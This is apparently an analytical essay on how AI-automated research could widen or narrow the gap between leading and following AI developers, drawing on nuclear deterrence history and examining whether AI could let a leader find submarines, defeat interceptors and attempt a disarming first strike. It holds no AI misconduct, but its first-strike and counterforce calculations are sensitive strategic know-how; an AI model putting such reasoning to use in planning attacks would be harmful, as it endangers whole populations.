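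METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI would need 2.7 years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the earlier rate was unusually low. Pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI made nearly all its progress through later stages of training. A loss curve also can't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

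Human researchers could have produced much of the drop. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply the accumulated research all at once and use computing power it had not yet exploited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw offers this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

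Measurement error could also explain part of the drop, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the result.

Pachocki himself expects the main effect of AI on pretraining to come later. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could begin as soon as 2027. The published curve is good evidence that a leader's pretraining has improved quickly but only weak evidence that AI is doing the research. Better evidence would include the share of technical advances that AI produced, which Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish.

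### How far behind the followers are

METR's assessment covers one American company, so it doesn't show whether AI has sped up research at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Moonshot trails Anthropic in general ability by about eight months, counted from Anthropic's first internal use. If Anthropic crossed its threshold in October 2026 and the same lag applies to research, a leading Chinese developer would cross it in roughly June 2027.

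That date could be too early. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those eight months as it used to make in 16. A follower still moving at the old pace would need the full 16 months to reach Anthropic's October level, so it would cross the threshold in early 2028.

Followers can also use the leader's products before they have equally good models of their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research-related abilities of public models are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A follower that can buy access to these models gets some of the research speed-up early, though the leader can keep its best model for its own staff.

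A follower can keep improving its models without improving its pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same pretraining loss. Their scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). A follower without enough compute for larger pretraining runs might therefore still reach the research threshold, but later.

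### One year behind at a faster pace

Suppose the follower has 1 unit of effective compute, the leader has 10, and AI that can speed up research requires 100. Each side's effective compute grows tenfold a year before it crosses this threshold and a hundredfold a year afterwards. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, it rises twice as fast after the threshold, which matches Anthropic's definition.

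| Year | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100: crosses | 10 |
| 2 | 100: crosses | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 4 | 1 million | 100 million | 100 |

The ratio jumps from 10 to 100 during the year when only the leader has crossed the threshold, but the lag stays at one year throughout. The leader has 10,000 units in year 2, and the follower has them in year 3. Under any pattern of growth, the follower would go through the same stages one year after the leader, as long as each side's growth depended only on its own level.

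Automated research brings both sides to later thresholds sooner. At tenfold growth, the leader would have reached a million units in year 5 and the follower in year 6. With automated research, they get there in years 3 and 4. If the leader could prevent the follower from ever automating its research, the follower would still arrive in year 6, three years after the leader.

Even if the lag stays constant, the leader can also make much more progress during it than before. In the year before the follower crosses the threshold, the leader advances as far as it used to in two years. If research accelerated so sharply that the leader reached the limits of its hardware within eleven months, it would do so before the follower had started to accelerate. A planner therefore needs to know what the leader can do in that year and whether the follower can undo it afterwards.

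### Experiments need chips

The example assumes that two sides with the same AI make equally fast progress. But human researchers and AI agents both have to test their ideas, and a follower with fewer chips can run fewer tests. Suppose that after the follower crosses the threshold, its growth rises to only thirtyfold a year.

| Effective compute | Leader | Follower with hundredfold growth | Follower with thirtyfold growth |
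|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 10,000 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.4 |
| 1 million | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 4.7 |
| 100 million | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6.1 |

The slower follower still crosses every threshold, but its lag grows by about four months with each hundredfold rise in effective compute.

How serious this bottleneck is depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort *F* as

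*F* = (γ*K*^*ρ* + (1 − γ)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1) / σ

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose the two have equal weights, both start at 1, and AI raises labour a hundredfold without adding research compute. Effort then rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is 0.

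Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four developers, including DeepSeek, divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the developers used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

They then counted experiments close to the size of the best models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computation got cheaper. The resulting estimate was −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

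The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the estimate based on near-frontier experiments, which is the one that implies a severe bottleneck.

More recent evidence counts against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour is almost useless unless compute grows faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training compute did not grow any faster. AI could hardly have caused that if the most severe version were true. But Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck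 in the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

However, if Josephson is right that the biggest gains come from methods that need large scale, AI researchers without enough compute to find and test those methods might improve their models only slowly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small. Suppose a company's old methods would need 3.3 times as much compute to match its new ones. If part of that gain came from training at a larger scale, the multiple might be 2.5 at the old scale.

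Davidson invented those numbers, but the difference lowers the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by about a quarter, measured in logarithms. If the feedback from AI to research is barely strong enough to sustain itself, losing a quarter of it could turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

Human work could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Adding AI labour then helps less and less until AI can do those tasks too. A follower with good researchers but few chips would be slowed less by this bottleneck than by a shortage of experiments.

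Automation could make a lack of chips a bigger disadvantage than it is today. Under Cotra's formula, a follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute has √0.1, or 32 per cent, of the leader's research effort. Once AI does all the research, labour also depends on chips, so the follower has a tenth of the leader's labour and compute, and its effort falls to 10 per cent of the leader's.

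A developer with a tenth of the leader's research effort won't necessarily make a tenth of the progress. In the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, diminishing returns eventually leave a steadily growing follower a constant factor behind the leader if the feedback from AI progress into further research is too weak to sustain itself. If the feedback is stronger, the ratio between them keeps growing. Smaller models also need smaller experiments, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can run as many tests relative to the size of its own models, though some of what it learns may not carry over to larger ones.

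The evidence best fits compute being a partial bottleneck on AI research. AI labour seems able to speed up research for now, but a follower with less compute will probably gain less from it than the leader. It makes sense for planners to treat a constant lag as a favourable case for the follower, unless the follower can copy much of what the leader finds.

### Can a short lead become decisive?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Cotra reasons that if AI already speeds up researchers about tenfold and the gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A leader eight months ahead could then have AI far beyond human ability while the follower was still catching up to today's models.

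A lasting lead in relative compute is not necessarily decisive. In the simple case, the leader has one year to make it decisive by doing something irreversible, such as gaining lasting military control or stopping the follower from crossing the threshold.

Shared methods could shorten the follower's one-year lag. Suppose the follower in the example gets every new method as soon as the leader finds it. Its growth then rises to a hundredfold in year 1, before its own AI can do research. The ratio between them stays at 10, but the lag falls to six months because the follower is growing faster. If each method takes six months to reach the follower, the lag settles at nine months.

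Developers have often caught up this way. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got the same gain from reasoning models as OpenAI about a year later, then moved ahead. Anthropic clearly thinks its current methods would help competitors, because it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But companies can withhold what they learn, as Anthropic did with these redactions. Secrets may become easier to keep once AI does more of the work, because fewer employees will need to know them, so fewer could take them to another company.

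Institutions might slow the leader before its head start becomes decisive. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption may lead companies to keep people in research jobs that AI could do. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI training, from the broad ones the wider economy needs. A leader could therefore get much better at AI research without gaining as much power in the rest of the world.

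Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits for loss and other measures. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Lorica explains one of them: companies could turn to reinforcement learning instead. If Ivanov's result for open-weight models holds more widely, capping loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

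Such limits change the lag only if they slow one side more than the other. If the leader in the example paused for six months and the follower kept going, the lag would fall from a year to six months. If each paused for six months on reaching the same level of ability, the lag would stay at a year.

So far, there is more evidence that followers can catch up than that a leader can pull away for good. Followers have repeatedly matched earlier frontier models within months, while the estimated feedback from AI to research was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026. But that estimate predates METR's findings at Anthropic, which Davidson thinks show a much stronger effect on research labour than he expected. If the feedback does become self-sustaining, companies and governments may have only months to respond, and any limits not agreed beforehand will probably come too late.

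## What nuclear arsenals show about sufficiency and superiority

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It had a larger arsenal than the Soviet Union for most of the next three decades, and it has always had a far larger one than China. Strategists have argued since 1946 about what the extra weapons are worth once a rival has enough to retaliate. A leader with ten times a follower's compute faces a similar question. Answers to the nuclear question can be tested against eighty years of history.

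### How many bombs are enough

In his chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that if 2,000 atomic bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. He thought a bomb was too powerful to waste on anything much smaller than a city, and each country had a limited number of cities. The United States then had 92 with at least 100,000 people. Once an attacker had destroyed the cities of that size, each further bomb would achieve much less.

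Brodie's figure is far higher than the number of cities because many bombs would never arrive. In another of his examples, an attacker that needs 500 hits and has 5,000 bombs can lose nine out of ten on the way. He thought great powers could afford such stocks. The first bombs came out of a $2 billion programme, or $100 million each if there were 20 of them, but the physicist Robert Oppenheimer expected the existing plants to make more for about $1 million apiece. A follower had to build the plants first, which had taken over three quarters of the American money, but it could then reach a sufficient stock without matching the leader's.

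A sufficient stock of bombs is a fixed threshold, but only those that survive an enemy attack count towards it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, therefore wanted to spread the retaliatory force over many sites, underground where possible, with its own communications and a commander who could act even if the government was gone. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attacker, because no victory would be worth losing its own cities. Brodie admitted that nobody could work out in advance how many bombs would be enough, and he expected governments to build more than that, partly as insurance and partly for political effect.

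By the late 1970s each superpower had thousands of warheads, and some American strategists wanted more options for fighting a limited nuclear war. In *Why nuclear superiority doesn't matter*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1979) replied that better options would not remove the danger of a limited war becoming unlimited. Neither side could protect itself in an all-out war, so Jervis argued in a later article that neither could win one. On this view, the side that cares more about the outcome of a crisis and will run the greater risk tends to prevail, and the size of the arsenals matters little.

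### A short monopoly and a small arsenal

Brodie thought the American monopoly would be brief and that other great powers would know how to make bombs within five to ten years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Graylin's opinion essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites this four-year monopoly as a reason to doubt that any country could keep a permanent lead in AI.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States never used force to keep its monopoly. Brodie pointed to the country's weariness of war and to a constitution that seemed to forbid striking first. The United States also had few bombs at first, possibly fewer than 20 in August 1945, far short of the number he thought would destroy a large economy. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the monopoly. A leading country with more bombs or fewer scruples might have gained much more from the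 four-year monopoly.

China is the clearest example of a follower that settled for a sufficient arsenal. It tested its first bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades kept no more than a few hundred warheads while the two superpowers built tens of thousands each. Analysts call such a force a minimum deterrent, because only a few of its weapons need to survive an attack for it to retaliate. No nuclear power has launched a major war against China since. That fits Brodie's argument but doesn't prove it, because invading China would have been disastrous even if it had no bomb.

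China's nuclear arsenal faced its hardest test in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought over islands in the Ussuri River and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats. The arsenal was only five years old and probably too exposed to be sure of surviving a first strike. Scholars still disagree about which side won the confrontation.

### Do larger arsenals win crises?

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seemed to contradict each other. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence. Compellence means using threats to make another state change its behaviour, while deterrence means using them to stop a state from doing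 something. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* describes the data that Sechser and Fuhrmann used.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1946–2001 | 210 threats demanding a change, 1918–2001 |
| Main comparison | The side with more warheads against the side with fewer | Challengers with nuclear weapons against challengers without |
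| Finding | The side with more wins more often | Nuclear-armed challengers succeed no more often |

The studies measure different things. Kroenig asks whether the relative size of the arsenals matters once both sides have nuclear weapons, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly ask whether having them at all helps a state coerce others. A country could need nuclear weapons to be safe from attack and still find them useless for taking a province from its neighbour.

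Kroenig's explanation is that a superior state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore risk one more readily. Suppose a state values winning a crisis at 1 and puts its losses in a nuclear war at 100. Standing firm is worth it only if the risk of war is below about 1 per cent. If a larger arsenal halves its expected losses to 50, the state can accept a risk of about 2 per cent and will hold out longer than an opponent that cannot accept that much. But extra weapons can reduce a state's losses only by destroying enemy weapons before launch. In Brodie's example, the side with 6,000 bombs still loses its cities, so it gains nothing from Kroenig's mechanism.

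The statistical evidence for Kroenig's finding is fragile. In a draft reanalysis, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) point out that his 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side. When one side of a pair wins, the other cannot, so the second observation adds little. Kroenig tried to allow for this, but a coding error grouped the data wrongly. In his original results, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if superiority made no difference was 0.3 per cent. Fixing the error raised it to 4 per cent, and a better correction for small samples raised it to 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit.

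With so few cases, a few judgements about history can decide the result. Kroenig counted the Ussuri River crisis as a Soviet victory. Higgins and colleagues call it a stalemate because Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island afterwards. They also doubt that the United States won the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis, since China had arguably wanted only to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence. They propose several other changes, such as dropping France from the 1961 Berlin crisis because it had no usable arsenal yet. If a reader gives the full set of revisions just a 5 per cent chance of being right, Kroenig's finding is no longer statistically significant, even at the looser 10 per cent level.

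Kroenig's scoring also treats a compromise as a failure to win. Jervis thought that the more historians learned about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the more it looked like a compromise rather than an American victory. If he was right, neither side won the crisis under Kroenig's scoring.

Besides the coding problem, the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority are hard to separate, because the side with more nuclear weapons also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the cases. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having an assured second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked first. This finding supports Brodie, but it comes from the same 26 pairs, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

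Sechser and Fuhrmann's larger sample has a different weakness. On the blog The Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) objected that in 10 of the 29 models in their online appendix, nuclear-armed challengers did significantly worse than others, which he found hard to believe. One possible reason for this result is that strong states demand more. If a strong state demands 80 per cent of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 20 per cent, and each gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains four times as much land on average.

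States also choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that a state that expects to lose usually backs down early, so the crises that escalate are between well-matched opponents, and neither side's arsenal predicts the result. The exception is a surprise threat, such as America's against Japan in 1945, because the target could not take the weapon into account beforehand.

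Most crises in these datasets involved no nuclear threat. An earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024), counts only ten real attempts at nuclear compellence since 1945, of which about three worked: against Japan, in Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Bell and Macdonald add in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that the answer changes with the choice of cases.

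We therefore can't tell from the record whether superiority helps in a crisis. The case for sufficiency rests mainly on Brodie's reasoning about damage, and that reasoning is strong as long as enough weapons survive.

### When enough stops being enough

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming harder to protect. For decades, states kept their weapons in hardened silos or hid them on submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles now threaten the silos, and better sensors make the submarines and launchers easier to find. If an attack on an enemy's weapons, which strategists call counterforce, works well enough, a follower can fall back below a threshold it had already crossed without losing any technical ability.

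The effect on a small arsenal can be sudden. The table assumes that the leader strikes first and that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Chance that the leader destroys each weapon | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of the 20 survives | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none of the 200 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 in a million | 100 | Practically zero |
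| 90% | 2 | 12% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 2 | 13% |

If a first strike has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, 20 weapons deter almost as well as 200. If that chance is 99 per cent, 20 may not deter at all, although a cautious leader might still refuse to accept an 18 per cent chance of losing a city. Real weapons also share radars and command systems, so a single strike could disable many at once and leave the follower worse off than the table suggests.

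The ratio between two arsenals matters again under a counterforce strategy, in which each side targets the other's weapons. Suppose a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the leader knows where all 2,000 of the follower's weapons are. With 2,000 warheads of its own, the leader would leave about 400 intact. With 6,000, it could aim three at each weapon and leave about 16. Brodie could dismiss the extra 4,000 bombs because he assumed that cities were the only targets worth hitting.

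Governments have behaved as if Brodie might be wrong. Lieber and Press, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), write that both superpowers knew the benefits of nuclear primacy and "neither was willing to risk falling behind". That is evidence of what the two governments feared, but Brodie had predicted that they would overbuild anyway. China's behaviour is stronger evidence, because it was content with a small force for so long. It has been enlarging its arsenal rapidly in recent years, and one plausible reason is fear that the old one might not survive an American first strike.

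### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Brodie's argument depends on a limit to the damage that matters, and some uses of AI have such a limit. An attacker that has shut down a country's electricity grid gains little from a model that could do it more skillfully. A follower able to do this in reply could deter some attacks however much compute the leader has. But engineers can repair a grid, and a leader might accept a week without power but would never accept the loss of its cities. The follower's threat can therefore deter moderate pressure but is probably too weak when the stakes are very high.

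A nuclear weapon also loses its value slowly. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city today, because a city can't do much to adapt. AI attacks on neglected networks may stay effective for nearly as long, but a single fix can end an attack on a well-run network. A state that demonstrates its best way into a rival's network has therefore probably lost it. Nuclear powers never had this problem, because they could test a bomb in the open to prove that it worked and still have a usable weapon.

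Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. Graylin points out that software is almost impossible to secure the way governments guard the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best public ones by months, so a monopoly on an AI ability will probably be far shorter than the four-year American nuclear monopoly, unless the leader keeps the model to itself. Copying also helps a follower's AI survive, because the follower can hide the model's weights on a few disks, though the data centre that runs them is harder to hide.

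The speed of change in AI, however, favors the leader. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design of 1945, and being four years out of date hardly mattered. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-year lead is a 10,000-fold advantage and a six-month lead is about a threefold one. Graylin argues that AI is not a static superweapon and that rivals will therefore replicate whatever the leader builds. But the same rapid change gives the leader repeated chances to find something that makes the follower's deterrent obsolete, such as a way to track the submarines that Pruet and colleagues worry about.

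The last difference is that bombs have hardly any use besides deterrence and war, while chips have many. Brodie could call bombs beyond the necessary number a luxury because they would sit in storage. A leader's spare chips can do research, write software or serve customers, so a follower with enough AI to deter an attack may still fall further behind in everything else. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed despite having as many warheads as any other country.

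## Whether a follower's defensive AI can block decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough for one actor to dominate all others against their will. A country could lack one even if it were much richer than its rivals and won most disputes with them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a rival's infrastructure would give the leader a large advantage but leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Only a "strategic monopoly" on power would leave the rival at the leader's mercy.

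*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay by Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between decisive and "overwhelming" advantages. A leader with a decisive advantage has almost no chance of failing to get what it wants, and one with an overwhelming advantage would also suffer almost no losses. A leader that was sure to win might still hold back if a few surviving warheads could reach its cities. To avoid domination, a follower therefore only has to keep the leader's expected losses too high for it to accept.

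### Why blocking looks easier than dominating

The political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest case for the follower in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To disarm a nuclear rival, a leader needs either a first strike that destroys practically every weapon or a defence that stops practically every one. It has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time, because the follower needs only one of them to get through.

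Many of the follower's options require little or no AI. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the follower could send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal, where no enemy ship could follow. A commander can also choose a route by tossing a coin, and no AI could predict that route without information it cannot get.

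Like Jervis, Fearon thinks the weaker side can win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome. But he accepts that AI might help a leader seize marginal territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. The argument therefore applies much better to a follower's survival than to its lesser interests.

A follower without nuclear weapons has to rely on resistance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. These cases show that an occupation can take more lives and money than a leader will accept. They are weaker evidence that resistance would work if AI also reduces those losses, for example by replacing soldiers and informers with drones and automated surveillance.

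### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine may have gained nothing.

AI could improve the search for submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its service. Shipyards cannot adapt that fast. *Preserving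 security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that work on the first submarine of the class formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

Physics limits how well sensors can detect submarines, so even a century of progress might not make the oceans transparent. Pimpale describes several of these limits in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, although he thinks AI could make a disarming strike possible. A submarine's magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, so doubling a detector's range takes eight times the sensitivity. A Chinese detector from 2017 could pick up a submarine 6 kilometres away, and covering ten million square miles at that range would take about 230,000 fixed detectors. Satellite lasers can reach submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, but clouds and sea ice block them. Radar satellites can detect a submarine's wake, mainly when the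 submarine moves quickly or near the surface.

Pimpale proposes using satellites to find each submarine's rough position and underwater drones to follow it from there. He estimates that a leader with good enough AI could build such a system in two to four years. The follower would need at least five to seven years to produce new submarines, even if AI did most of the design work.

Without waiting for new submarines, the follower can send its existing ones deeper, slow them down or hide them under ice. It can also lead a pursuing drone past friendly sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The researcher Tom Stefanick, whose study both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least twenty years. Pimpale replies that this may not hold if only one side has the AI to make many years of progress at once. Their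 disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the AI gap, and Stefanick's forecast applies to a follower that stays within months of the leader.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and plenty of launcher photographs to train a model on. China and Russia can respond with netting, tunnels, dummy launchers and faster driving. Their own AI could also plan unpredictable routes or test whether a dummy fools an image-recognition model, although a dummy that fools their model might not fool the leader's.

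A more serious weakness is that both countries keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. In a surprise attack, most of their weapons would be at known locations, and only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but Pimpale thinks leaders would need more than fifteen minutes to assess the warning and order a response. The follower can reduce this danger without any AI by keeping more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, though that costs money and makes accidents more likely.

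### Intercepting what survives

The leader does not have to destroy every weapon on the ground if it can shoot down the rest. Whether it can afford the interceptors depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other side's spending. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, where the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on offence.

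Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this ratio by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. If interceptors cost $100,000 each and the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could buy ten interceptors for the price of one missile.

That would take a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor. Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the two sides level. Cheap decoys would also help the follower, because they are hard for interceptors to distinguish from warheads in space. The table assumes that each missile carries one warhead, that every interceptor hits and that decoys cost almost nothing.

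| Price of an interceptor | Leader's cost per $1 million missile, no decoys | Leader's cost per $1 million missile, ten decoys |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $1.1 million |

With ten decoys that the leader cannot tell from the warhead, the leader still pays slightly more than the follower, even after the hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. AI that could pick out the warhead would return the leader to the figures in the middle column, so the ability to recognise decoys matters as much as the price of interceptors.

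Even a tenfold saving is uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on producing what they sell. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require production to get 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale thinks cheaper components could provide much of that reduction. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But factories, fuel and test flights would still cost money.

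The follower's AI can also lower its own costs. If missiles and interceptors both become ten times cheaper, the cost ratio remains ten to one in the follower's favour. The leader gains only from savings the follower has not yet matched, so a follower with a similar AI industry and good factories can keep the price of its deterrent competitive.

Existing missile defences are far too small. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting, according to Pimpale. Firing three at each warhead would stop about 91 per cent of warheads, but there are only enough interceptors for 14. Winter-Levy cites a possible American programme that would cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

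Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would require more than 1,600 interceptors in the constellation. At that rate, 100,000 could stop only about 60 missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. A follower could overwhelm the system by grouping its launchers, but that would make them easier to destroy before launch.

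The leader's best chance is to combine a first strike with missile defence. China has around 600 warheads. The table shows how many would reach their targets if the leader struck first and each warhead survived or failed independently.

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted after launch | Average number that arrive, out of 600 | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 60 | Practically zero |
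| 90% | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Two systems that each work 90 per cent of the time are far from enough. The follower can also add warheads. Going from 600 to 1,200 would cut the leader's chance of escaping unharmed in the third row from 55 to 30 per cent. In practice, warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together, which gives the leader better odds of escaping unharmed but makes a failure worse. If the 600 were split evenly among six submarines and a first strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all six 94 per cent of the time. Missing one would leave 100 warheads to intercept.

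### How sure the leader has to be

The leader also has to decide whether the risk is worth taking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for this. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the attack. The strike breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so the value of winning must be at least

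*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose an attack sets the leader back 1 unit whether or not it succeeds, and retaliation after a failed attack does another 100 units of damage. For the attack to be worthwhile, winning must be worth at least 102 units if the chance of success is 50 per cent, about 12 if it is 90 per cent, and about 2 if it is 99 per cent. A leader that is almost certain of success may therefore attack for a fairly small gain.

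But the leader cannot rehearse the attack. It can test a sensor or an interceptor, but not thousands of them working together against a real enemy trying to deceive them. Suppose its simulations show a 99 per cent chance of success, but it thinks there is one chance in ten that they are badly wrong and the strike would fail. The overall chance of success is then 89 per cent, and winning has to be worth over 13 units instead of 2.

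The follower's defensive AI is probably most useful for creating this kind of doubt. It does not have to beat the leader's sensors every time if it can create enough false signals to keep the leader unsure. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset better surveillance. He also thinks that combining all the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be computationally impossible, however capable the AI, though Winter-Levy would not go that far.

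Some governments may accept more damage than others. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so weakening a rival's arsenal is worthwhile even if some warheads get through. A leader that takes this view can attack with a lower chance of full success than the table suggests. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader more willing to consider an attack.

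*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much worse conclusion for the follower. Its model of an AI race assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser has no credible second strike. The model shows how dangerous a race would be under that assumption, but not whether a follower could keep its deterrent.

### A thousand flaws

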